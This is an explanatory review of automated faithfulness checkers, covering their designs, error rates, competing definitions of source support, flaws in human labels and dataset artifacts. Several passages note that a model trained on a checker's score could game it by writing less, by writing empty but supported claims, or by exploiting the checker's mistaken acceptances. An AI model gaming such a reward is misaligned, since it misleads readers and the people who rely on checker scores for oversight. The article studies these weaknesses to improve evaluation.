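# Do automated faithfulness checkers measure entailment from sources?

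## What faithfulness checkers do and where they are used

A faithfulness checker is an automatic system that takes a source text and a claim and returns a verdict or score on whether the source supports the claim. Vendors also call these systems hallucination detectors or groundedness detectors. They exist because language models often add details that are not in the source when they summarise a document or answer a question from retrieved pages. Support means, roughly, that the source alone gives a careful reader sufficient grounds for the claim. An answer is faithful when its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true, so a correct fact from outside the source counts against the answer. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) defend this strictness in *TRUE*, a comparison of twelve checking methods on eleven datasets, arguing that people can settle what follows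 from a given text more easily than what is true of the world. A separate literature uses "faithfulness" for whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached an answer.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the source is this notice: "Harwick library will close on 3 June for repairs to its roof. The council expects the work to take eight weeks. Borrowers can return books at the town hall." A language model is asked what is happening to the library and answers: "The library in Harwick shuts on 3 June for roof repairs. The council will pay for the work out of this year's budget." The notice supports the first sentence of the answer. The second sentence is plausible and mentions the council and the work, which are both in the notice, but nothing in the notice is about who pays.

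A checker first splits the answer into claims. The simplest unit is the sentence, but the closure sentence contains both a date and a reason, which some checkers would test separately. In the budget sentence, "the work" means nothing without the sentence before it. To avoid this problem, some pipelines rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, a step known as decontextualisation. However, *MiniCheck* (2024), by Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett, reports that rewriting changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims in seven datasets and did not improve any checker's average accuracy.

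The checker next needs passages to compare with each claim. It can use every sentence of a three-sentence notice, but a long report or a search index requires a retrieval step, and if that step misses the right passage, a supported claim will look unsupported. The checker then scores each pair of passage and claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closure claim scores 0.97 against the first sentence of the notice and almost nothing against the others, while the budget claim scores 0.21 against the sentence about the council's timetable and less against the others. The checker keeps the best score for each claim, so with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts the closure claim and rejects the budget claim.

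The checker then combines the verdicts, and the outcome depends on how it does so. If it reports the share of accepted claims, it returns one half. If it requires every claim to be accepted, the whole answer fails. But if it averages the raw scores before applying the threshold, it gets 0.59 and passes the answer, including the budget sentence. Honovich and colleagues found this problem when reading misclassified examples. Methods that average over the parts of a text can give a high score to one that is sound except for a small detail. Taking the lowest score instead would catch more of these errors but also reject more sound text.

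### How the main designs compute a score

Several designs borrow from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. With the Harwick notice as the premise, "The library closes in June" is an entailment, "The library stays open all summer" is a contradiction, and the budget sentence is neutral because the notice neither confirms it nor rules it out. Faithfulness checkers usually merge contradiction and neutral into one label, "unsupported".

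Early attempts to use NLI models as checkers did badly, in one case barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to researchers giving whole documents to models trained on pairs of sentences. SummaC instead runs the NLI model on every pair of source sentence and summary sentence, keeps the best entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In the paper's example, the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67, and the low score identifies the unsupported sentence. When given the full document and summary at once, the same NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

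When a checker relies on the single best match, one stray high score is enough for an unsupported claim to pass. A second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole distribution of scores for each sentence, sorted into 50 bins and weighted by a small trained layer. Another problem is that a summary sentence may combine facts from two source sentences, with neither entailing it alone. The case for splitting texts into sentences weakens as models grow. Honovich and colleagues trained an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, ran it on undivided texts, and got an average of 81.5 on nine datasets, against 81.4 for SummaC. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, which give the percent chance that a randomly chosen supported text outscores a randomly chosen unsupported one, so random guessing would score 50.

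Question-answering metrics are less direct. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) takes the names and nouns in a summary, generates a question to which each is the answer, and puts the question to a second model that has only the source. The score is the word overlap between the two answers. For Harwick, "When does the library close?" yields "3 June" from both texts. "What will the council use to pay for the work?" has no answer in the notice and scores zero. A correct answer can also score zero if it is worded differently, as "ACL" shares no word with "Association for Computational Linguistics". QuestEval then generates questions from the source to check whether the summary covers the important content, and merges the two results, so the final score measures coverage as well as faithfulness. On one set of human ratings, the score based only on questions from the summary correlated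 at 0.465 with judged consistency, and the merged score at 0.42.

A third group consists of models trained specifically as checkers. AlignScore, from 2023, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck has 770 million parameters but was trained on only 35,000 examples, many of them synthetic cases in which a claim is supported only by two separate sentences of the document together. MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and returns a score. If there are several documents, one that supports the sentence is enough. *MiniCheck* reports an average balanced accuracy (defined below) of 74.7 percent on a benchmark of ten datasets, against 75.3 percent for GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. The full run cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into smaller facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and lowered MiniCheck's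 by 1.4 points.

Splitting is nevertheless the whole idea of FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built it for biographies written by language models, where they counted 4.4 pieces of information in an average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40 percent of such sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each fact, and another model, given passages and fact, answers "True" or "False". If A is the set of atomic facts in a response y, and C the knowledge source, the score is

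f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A).

The formula gives a wrong birthplace and a wrong middle initial the same weight. It also assumes that the source never contradicts itself and that whether it supports a fact is never debatable. Because the denominator includes only facts in the response, a model can raise its score by writing less. The method is also laborious. *MiniCheck* counts 130 to 205 separate checks for one biography of 110 to 150 words if each fact is checked against five documents.

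The last design is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to give a verdict. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), the user's request and the complete response. A response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim. Three models from different companies assess each response separately, and the benchmark averages their results because models tend to favour their own output. A further prompt disqualifies responses that avoid error by saying very little, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" in reply to a question about what the challenges were.

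All of these designs are still in use. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) graded the citations in AI-written research briefs first with an NLI model and SummaC's best-match rule, then with HHEM-2.1-Open, a checker that the company Vectara trained for the purpose. *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarisation for low-resource languages, presents QuestEval and the simpler, related QAGS as evaluation frameworks. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. MiniCheck was still the leading checker of its size when Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own in *PrefixNLI*. LLM judges produce the scores on the FACTS leaderboard.

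### Counting a checker's errors

A checker can go wrong by rejecting a claim that the source supports or by accepting one that it does not. A single accuracy figure hides the difference, as a test from the FACTS Grounding project makes plain. Before settling on their judges, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on each and compared the verdicts with human labels. The table gives the counts for GPT-4o with two of the templates, worked back from the published percentages, and adds a "checker" that accepts everything. (The paper puts the test set at 402 responses; the percentages fit 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded ones, 406 in all.)

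| GPT-4o with | Grounded, accepted | Grounded, rejected | Ungrounded, accepted | Ungrounded, rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA template | 339 | 5 | 61 | 1 | 83.7% |
| JSON template | 285 | 59 | 20 | 42 | 80.5% |
| No model: accept everything | 344 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 84.7% |

The true accept rate (TPR in many papers) is the share of supported items that the checker accepts. It is 98.5 percent (339 of 344) with the SimpleQA template and 82.8 percent with the JSON template. The false accept rate (FPR) is the share of unsupported items that the checker accepts. It is 98.4 percent (61 of 62) with the SimpleQA template and 32.3 percent with the JSON template. Youden's J is the true accept rate minus the false accept rate. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to support. J is about 0.51 with the JSON template and 0.002 with the SimpleQA template.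 The SimpleQA template therefore agrees with human labels 83.7 percent of the time almost entirely because most responses in the set were grounded.

Balanced accuracy, the usual measure in this field, is J rescaled to (1 + J)/2. It averages the true accept rate and the share of unsupported items that the checker rejects, so guessing scores 50 percent. Laban and colleagues adopted it because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranged from under 7 percent to over 90. Plain accuracy would have rewarded a checker for rejecting everything on some datasets and accepting everything on others. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent corresponds to a J of about 0.49, roughly halfway between guessing (0) and perfect performance (1).

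Jacovi and colleagues chose templates by macro-F1, another measure that gives weight to both classes, and so used the JSON template for GPT-4o rather than the SimpleQA template. Even so, the three judges with their chosen templates accepted 32, 45 and 56 percent of ungrounded responses, and choosing by J would have led to a different template for two of the three. The benchmark has since replaced these judges, which date from 2024, but the lesson about measures still applies.

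Where a checker returns a score, both rates also depend on the threshold, and a lower threshold accepts more claims of both kinds. In Chaganti's study, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the measured faithfulness of the same briefs from 0.67 to 0.49. Comparisons between set-ups held at both thresholds, but a statement such as "58 percent of citations hold up" means little without the threshold.

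### Four uses

The most visible use of faithfulness checkers is to score models on benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompts of FACTS Grounding, uses newer judges, and makes the result one of four parts of a wider factuality ranking. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led the overall table but scored 69.0 on grounding, five points behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are the percentages of responses that the judges passed. If the judges err equally often on both models, the models' order is still correct even if their scores are not, but a five-point gap could arise solely because the judges are more lenient towards one model's style of writing.

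A checker can also act as a filter between a model and its reader. Chaganti's research agent, a prototype that runs on a laptop, includes a gate that deletes claims a checker finds unsupported. The gate raised the share of supported claims from 0.44 to 0.69, as measured by a different checker that was not used in the editing. The share of relevant papers cited in the agent's briefs fell from 0.39 to 0.27. High average accuracy offers little reassurance in this role, because each wrong verdict either removes a supported claim or lets an unsupported one reach the reader.

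The third use is helping people oversee AI-written reports. The longer briefs in the same study contain up to about 20 cited claims each, and few readers will open every source. Claim-by-claim grades like those Chaganti recorded could direct a reviewer to the doubtful claims. But the study's two checkers, which passed 51 and 52 percent of 9,226 claims, gave the same verdict on only 74.9 percent of them. On a brief with 20 claims, a reviewer who switched checkers would see about five verdicts change. The study had no human labels to show which checker was right, so it supports the idea of such an aid more than the reliability of either checker.

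Finally, a checker's score can serve as a reward in training. Harary and colleagues describe how Roit and colleagues did this in 2023 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score higher. An NLI model scored only the finished text, because NLI models expect complete sentences. Harary and colleagues trained a checker that can score unfinished text and used it to steer a summariser away from unsupported words as it wrote. They suggest it could also provide a training reward. This use demands more of a checker than the others do, because training pushes the model towards whatever the checker rewards, including unsupported claims that it mistakenly accepts.

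### What agreement with human labels leaves open

Human labels record whether a source supports a claim. When a checker agrees with them, its verdicts correlate with support on that data, but much simpler measures may do so too. Honovich and colleagues used one as a baseline, scoring how many words two texts share. On BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies paired with the passages they should be based on, this baseline scored 86.4, beating the large NLI model's 82.6, because the grounded replies shared far more words with their passages than the ungrounded ones did. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs use nearly the same words whether or not they mean the same thing, the baseline fell to 51.1, about chance, while the NLI model scored 86.4.

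Someone who saw only the BEGIN result might have concluded that counting shared words detects support. The same doubt applies to far more capable checkers, which could rely on other cues, such as a turn of phrase common in false claims or what a model learned about the subject in training. A checker might reject the Harwick budget sentence because the notice doesn't mention money. It might also accept the sentence because the sentence mentions the council and the work, or because councils usually do pay for library roofs. The question is whether the verdicts of checkers in use depend on the relation between source and claim, or on cues that accompany that relation in the usual test data but may not elsewhere.

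## What it means for a source to support a claim

To find out whether a checker's verdicts depend on support, we first need to define support. Researchers in linguistics, philosophy and language technology have proposed several definitions, mainly logical entailment, textual entailment and attribution, which lead to different verdicts on ordinary sentences. Whether a claim is true is a separate matter, though both people and checkers can easily confuse truth with support.

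### Entailment, attribution and truth

Logical entailment is the strictest candidate definition of support. One text logically entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance in which the first is true. For example, "Harwick library will close on 3 June" entails "A library will close in June". Once the meanings of the words are fixed, whether one text entails another does not depend on the reader's judgement.

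The logical definition of entailment fits ordinary reading badly, however, as *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows with counterexamples. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have come to belong to another country. Yet every text entails a sentence that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not", and a text that contradicts itself entails everything. A short list of axioms also entails theorems that only specialists can derive. A checker that applied the definition literally would have to accept any claim if the source contradicted itself even once.

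Textual entailment is looser. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), a report on the first of a series of competitions for inference systems, defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H when someone who reads T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". The reader may use a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. Later rounds kept this definition, and its wording is almost unchanged in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*.

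One example from the first competition pairs a news sentence about a May 1993 shootout that killed a cardinal with the hypothesis that he died in 1993. In theory he could have been wounded that May and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as an entailment because the context made a death in 1993 much more likely. Their guidelines let them assume that a company has a chief executive and that a chief executive is an employee, but not highly specific facts such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture.

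"Most likely true" is too weak a standard in some cases. If John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but a text that mentions only his entry doesn't establish that he did. Korman and colleagues therefore drop the reference to probability. On their definition, T entails H relative to a group of readers if a typical member of the group would be *justified* in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses. They write "justified" because readers don't draw every inference open to them. They specify a group because background knowledge differs. A New Zealander would be justified in inferring from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that Rudd is from New Zealand, but most other people have never heard of Tauranga.

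Attribution emphasizes where the support for a claim comes from. Rashkin and colleagues, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), call their version "attributable to identified sources". An annotator first decides whether the claim is understandable in its context, then whether a reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [claim]". The source has to be a particular document or passage, so it is not enough that the claim seems well known.

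None of these relations guarantees that the claim is true. In another pair from the first competition, the text contains a government claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis states this without mentioning the government. The annotators marked it as an entailment. Someone applying the attribution test might insist on adding "according to the government", but neither judgment establishes whether the figure is correct.

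A faithfulness checker should detect whether the source alone gives a careful reader sufficient grounds to accept the claim. This standard combines several of these definitions. "Sufficient grounds" is close to justified inference and weaker than logical certainty, while the requirement that the source *alone* provide them comes from attribution. Readers need some background knowledge to understand any text, so "alone" has to mean something like "without further specific facts about the subject", though the line between such facts and background knowledge is hard to draw.

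### Can anyone draw the boundary?

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch raised this problem in 2005, soon after the first competition. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) summarise the exchange that followed in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition with a stated limit on world knowledge. They also wanted annotators to distinguish entailment from implicature, which is what a writer conveys without strictly asserting it. Some implicatures come from particular words, such as the contrast suggested by "but". Others depend on the reader assuming that the writer is being cooperative, as when "most" suggests "not all".

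Christopher Manning argued in 2006 against prescribing which inferences are legitimate. He thought the annotation task should feel natural to people without training, and that systems should model the inferences people actually make, including implicatures. In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk given that April, Manning (2006) described the aim as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. Both sides preferred "inference" to "entailment" because the task in practice had already moved away from entailment as logicians define it.

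The field never formally settled the matter, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski observe a clear drift towards Manning's position. The builders of the large NLI datasets put natural judgements ahead of rigorous guidelines. This affects checkers, many of which start from NLI models or train on NLI data. An annotator who marks "The national language of Yemen is Arabic" as following from a sentence about Yemen being an Arab state is making a sensible inference for a search engine, but the label is doubtful for faithfulness because the source doesn't mention the language. A model trained on many such labels learns to fill gaps with general knowledge, so it will be too lenient when checking whether the source itself supports a claim.

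For faithfulness, then, Zaenen and colleagues have the stronger argument about knowledge, because the check is meant to test where the grounds for a claim come from. Manning's side has the stronger argument about practicality, since nobody can list in advance every fact a reader may use. Even the guidelines of Dagan and colleagues gave examples only from the two ends of the scale and left annotators to judge the cases in between.

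*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) introduced VeriGray, a summarisation benchmark that has a third class for claims a reader can verify only with outside knowledge, rather than forcing them into one of two classes. It reports a rate of about 6 percent unfaithful content for GPT-5, in addition to material in the third class. The extra label shows which cases are uncertain, but annotators still have to decide which knowledge counts as outside.

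### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six kinds of claim found in real answers. The verdicts are the most natural ones, but a few are debatable.

| Source | Claim | Logical entailment | Textual entailment | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement of 1000.3 | The figure is 1000 | No | Yes, where precision is unimportant | Yes, where precision is unimportant |
| A football report about "United" | A sentence about the "Red Devils" | No | Yes, for readers who know the nickname | Depends on the reader |
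| Most passengers survived the crash | Some passengers died | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Yemen is an Arab, Islamic and independent state | Yemen's national language is Arabic | No | Yes | No |
| Page 2: Dale & Sons will repair the roof. Page 30: Dale & Sons is a Leeds firm | A Leeds firm will repair the roof | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the two pages together |
| The Harwick notice | Something is happening to the library | Yes | Yes | Yes |

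The example of the rounded number comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, in which Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that people could reasonably dispute such cases. A reader might accept 1000 in a general description and reject it in a table of laboratory results, so the verdict depends on the number's purpose, which may not be stated in either text. People can also reject a numerical claim that the source logically entails. If 30 people died in a train accident, it logically follows that 27 did. Under the guidelines for the fifth entailment competition, this inference nevertheless did not count as entailment, presumably, as Korman and colleagues suggest, because people read "27 people died" as "only 27".

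In the nickname example, also from Seo and colleagues, a language model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for Manchester United and accepted the claim. An annotator who did not know the nickname could reasonably reject it. Korman and colleagues' definition handles this by specifying a group of readers. Benchmarks rarely specify one, and a checker built on a language model was probably trained on far more text about football than the annotator whose label serves as the standard has read. If the checker accepts the claim, it may be using prior knowledge as a well-informed reader would. Using prior knowledge becomes an error when that knowledge concerns the event the source describes, and not just what the words refer to.

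In the crash example, textual entailment gives the natural reading, since a writer who knew that everyone had survived would normally have said so. But the implicature also assumes that the writer knew what happened to everyone. A summary that turns "most survived" into "some died" presents the reader's inference about the writer as reported fact, which could matter a good deal in medical or legal summaries.

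The Leeds firm is the easiest case logically but one of the hardest to check in practice, because neither page supports the claim alone. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time may reject it. Longer chains of inference add another difficulty because, as Korman and colleagues point out, textual entailment is not transitive. Each step of a long proof may follow obviously from the one before, even though no ordinary reader could get from the first line to the last. How many steps a careful reader may take is again a matter of judgement.

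Distant passages can also remove support. Korman and colleagues give an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, in which "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really". The first sentence alone supports the claim that the tree was happy, but the two together do not. A best-match checker such as SummaC cannot detect the correction.

The empty sentence passes every test. If the question was "What is happening to the library?", then "Something is happening to the library" follows from the question as much as from the notice. A checker that accepts it is right about support, but it would have been right without reading the notice, so the verdict is no evidence that it compares the claim with the source. Adding many such claims to a test set would inflate the score of a checker that ignores the source, and a model in training could earn reward by writing them. These claims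 are supported but not useful, which is why the FACTS Grounding project screens for evasive responses with a separate prompt.

### Correct answers without support

A recent system produced many answers like the one in the Yemen case, so such cases aren't limited to old test sets. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes an entry to a competition to answer research questions about machine-learning papers. A program has to find the relevant papers among 27,487 and cite the page and any table or figure that contains the evidence. Chauhan used the same language model that ran the rest of the pipeline to check each answer against the raw text of its cited pages. The model saw nothing else from the papers and was instructed to count true but unstated claims as unsupported.

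On the development questions, the audit found support for 39 of 67 answer components. Among the multiple-choice answers, 15 of the 16 unsupported ones were correct, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones, although Chauhan had expected unsupported answers to be wrong more often. Free-form answers weakly fit that expectation, with 8 of 14 supported answers correct and 5 of 12 unsupported ones. If the system had withheld every multiple-choice answer that failed the audit, its multiple-choice accuracy would have fallen from 90.2 to 53.7 percent.

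These numbers are small, and the auditor was a language model whose verdicts no human checked in this comparison. An answer could fail the audit because the model remembered the paper from training, a possibility Chauhan raises, or because it read the answer on one page and cited another, since the final system showed it each whole paper. Some evidence, particularly equations, was also missing from the extracted text that the auditor saw. In one case the system correctly answered a question about an equation whose body was missing from that text. These figures therefore can't be used to determine how many answers came from memory. They do show that tests of correctness and support can pick out very different answers. A checker that judged whether claims are true, rather than whether the source supports them, could therefore agree well with an answer key and still fail at its task.

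### What the human labels record

A claim can be correct without being supported by its source, so benchmark builders ask people to label support directly. Seo and colleagues examined the quality of those labels in 14 public benchmarks covering news, medicine, law and other fields. Eleven of the benchmarks came from the MiniCheck researchers' collection. Seo and colleagues first used a language model to remove claims that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation" with no indication of what "this" is. That step discarded about 42 percent of the examples. They then removed claims copied nearly word for word from the source and balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 examples.

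Reading every example would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so the researchers gave them all to four language models and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three further model judges then assessed the reasoning behind each disagreement, and the researchers kept only reasoning that all three approved. This left 344 examples. Two of the researchers read each one to decide whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

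They judged 117 of the 344 examples mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, and attributed the remaining 68 to model errors. Across the whole set, 6.7 percent of the labels were wrong and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. The two annotators agreed on only 52.4 percent of the examples in the first round, and had to revisit 171 cases to separate real ambiguity from mistakes.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

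| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source has only part of a person's name and the claim has all of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several reasonable readings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | 1000.3 against 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

One example can belong to several rows. The football report, for instance, requires knowing the nickname and guessing from context which United the reporter meant.

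The corrected labels without the ambiguous examples form a benchmark called CLEARFACTS, and the ambiguous examples form another, GRAYFACTS. On the original labels, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck came second of nine checkers, with a macro-F1 of 73.4. On CLEARFACTS it scored 81.2 but fell to fifth, behind the same top checker and three reasoning models it had previously outscored, including o1. On GRAYFACTS, scored against the original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. MiniCheck's earlier advantage therefore came partly from matching labels that careful readers would dispute.

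The size of the change calls for some caution because human annotators reviewed an example only if a language model had disputed its label and other language models had approved the reasoning. Wrong labels that the models agreed with would therefore have stayed in place. The annotators also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, and a fluent argument can be persuasive. Both features favour language models over a specialised checker such as MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had flagged examples out of the ranking, but the remaining ones probably share many of the same biases. The very low scores on GRAYFACTS have a similar explanation, since it contains only examples where a language model had rejected the human label.

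A different kind of error arises when people give one label to a whole summary. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators accept a summary when most of it is sound. They tested this on four benchmarks with one label per summary. Five open-weight language models judged each sentence separately as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), and the researchers combined these scores by taking either the minimum, which follows the usual definition, or the mean. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers then measured which correlated better with the human label.

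On HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the mean did better than the minimum for all five judges. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for three of the five judges, mostly by small margins. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues indicate that small margins do not rule out a large bias. On AggreFact-CNN, the gap would be only 0.03 even if 60 percent of the labels followed the averaging rule.

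Unreliable judges alone could make the mean look better than the minimum, because a single mistaken 0 reduces the minimum to zero but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high a judge's error rate per sentence could be before this became a problem, then estimated the actual rates from 492 hand-labelled sentences. All five judges were below the limit, though the weakest reached 28.6 percent on AggreFact-Other, where the limit was 32.2 percent.

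More direct evidence came from summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40 percent of the summaries labeled "faithful" in AggreFact-Other, 14 percent in HaluEval, 7 percent in DiverSumm and 2 percent in AggreFact-CNN. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. The HaluEval cases may be weaker evidence about annotators than the others, because many of the errors were leftover website text in reference summaries from a news collection. Those summaries may have been labeled "faithful" more because of where they came from than because anyone read them leniently.

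The pattern also appeared within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets with human labels for each sentence, split the sentences into smaller claims, and had language models judge each claim. The mean of these judgments again matched the human labels better than the minimum did for every combination of judge and dataset, and a manual audit found unsupported details in some sentences that annotators had accepted. Annotators therefore have less text to check when they label sentences instead of summaries, but they can still accept unsupported details.

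If annotators average across claims, comparisons between checkers also become less reliable. On the Harwick answer, a checker that averages its scores would get credit for passing the budget sentence, while one that requires every claim to pass would be penalized for applying the definition correctly.

Human labels can also be too strict, as they were in the sample that Seo and colleagues took from AggreFact-CNN. Correction raised the number of supported claims from 47 to 62 and cut the number of unsupported ones from 47 to 21, with the rest going to the ambiguous set. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that AggreFact-CNN had the fewest suspicious "faithful" labels. No single correction, such as treating every label as somewhat generous, would therefore repair the benchmarks.

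### Is the relation too indeterminate to measure?

Someone could conclude from this that "support" is too indefinite to measure. If informed people disagree about whether a source supports a claim, a checker whose output differs from the label has not clearly made a mistake, and saying that it relies on the wrong cues assumes a right answer that may not exist.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski supply the best evidence for this position. They took 500 pairs of short texts from five NLI datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each. If disagreement were just noise, the judgements on a pair should cluster around one value. For 20 percent of the pairs, a model with a substantial second cluster fitted better, and across the dataset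 such models also predicted held-out judgements. People differed, for instance, on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and on whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their judgements averaged 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which would raise the variance by itself, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory. But it is discouraging for faithfulness checking, where sources often run to many pages. They recommend predicting the distribution of human judgements instead of a single label, which would require many raters for every test example.

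The objection is limited, however, because most pairs in the same study did show consensus around one value. Dagan and colleagues had relied on such cases from the start. Their two annotators agreed on roughly 80 percent of the original pairs. The team discarded the rest, along with another 13 percent that looked controversial, which removed about a third of the material. Competing teams later judged parts of the remaining test set themselves and matched the official labels on 95 and 96 percent of the pairs they examined.

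Clear cases are enough to expose a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the usual data only because some cue happens to accompany the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts the claim "The library will close on 3 June" when given the Harwick notice. If a tester replaces the notice with one about a swimming pool, the source no longer supports the claim under any definition in the table. If the checker still accepts the claim, it is basing its verdict on something other than the source. The test doesn't require a theory of implicature, because the tester can choose clear pairs like this one and avoid borderline ones.

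Random errors in the labels are a smaller threat than they may seem. Let t be a checker's true accept rate and f its false accept rate, and suppose that a fraction q of the labels in each class is wrong, independently of the checker's verdicts. The checker then accepts (1 − q)t + qf of the claims with the label "supported" and (1 − q)f + qt of those with the label "unsupported". Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, comes out as

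measured J = (1 − 2q)(t − f).

Seo and colleagues found that 6.7 percent of labels were wrong. With q at that level, a true J of 0.80 would appear as 0.69, while a true J of 0 would still appear as 0. Random mislabelling therefore makes good checkers look worse and narrows the measured gaps between them, but it cannot make a checker that ignores the source look competent.

If labels contain a systematic error such as averaging bias, where they follow the overall impression of a summary, a checker that follows the same cue will score well for the wrong reason. Clear cases reduce this risk somewhat, because people who check one short claim against one short source have less need to rely on an overall impression. But clear cases are not typical of real answers, where a tenth or more of the claims may be ambiguous. A test built from them can show that a checker uses a shortcut, but not how often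 the shortcut leads to wrong verdicts on real answers.

Selecting clear cases can also introduce cues that help predict the labels. Dagan and colleagues tried to avoid a strong link between entailment and shared words. They noticed afterwards that among pairs with very high word overlap, their annotators had chosen more non-entailments than entailments, which had affected the design or performance of some of the competing systems. A system can therefore predict some of the labels in such a set without working out whether one text entails the other, even if every label is correct and undisputed.

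## When the label can be guessed without comparing claim and source

The imbalance in the first entailment competition is a mild example of a dataset artifact, a pattern that predicts the label only because of how people built the dataset. Later datasets were much larger and had stronger artifacts. Many checkers start from NLI models trained on these datasets, so it matters how many labels a model could predict without comparing the two texts.

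### How instructions to crowd workers left clues

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, was the first large NLI dataset in English, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), crowd workers received a caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

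People who write many such sentences look for a routine, and the sample answers suggest several, such as replacing specific words with general ones, adding a purpose, or moving the subject somewhere else. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of these habits throughout the corpus. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" were typical of entailments. Neutral sentences often had modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", or a clause of purpose. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" (which rules out almost any activity) and "cat" were typical of contradictions, the last probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral sentences also tended to be longer than entailed ones.

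To measure how well these clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which is called a hypothesis-only baseline or, in fact-checking, a claim-only baseline. It labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. MultiNLI takes its premises from a wider range of writing, but its builders collected hypotheses in largely the same way, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). On MultiNLI, the classifier scored 53.9 percent on the kinds of writing it had trained on and 52.3 percent on others, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

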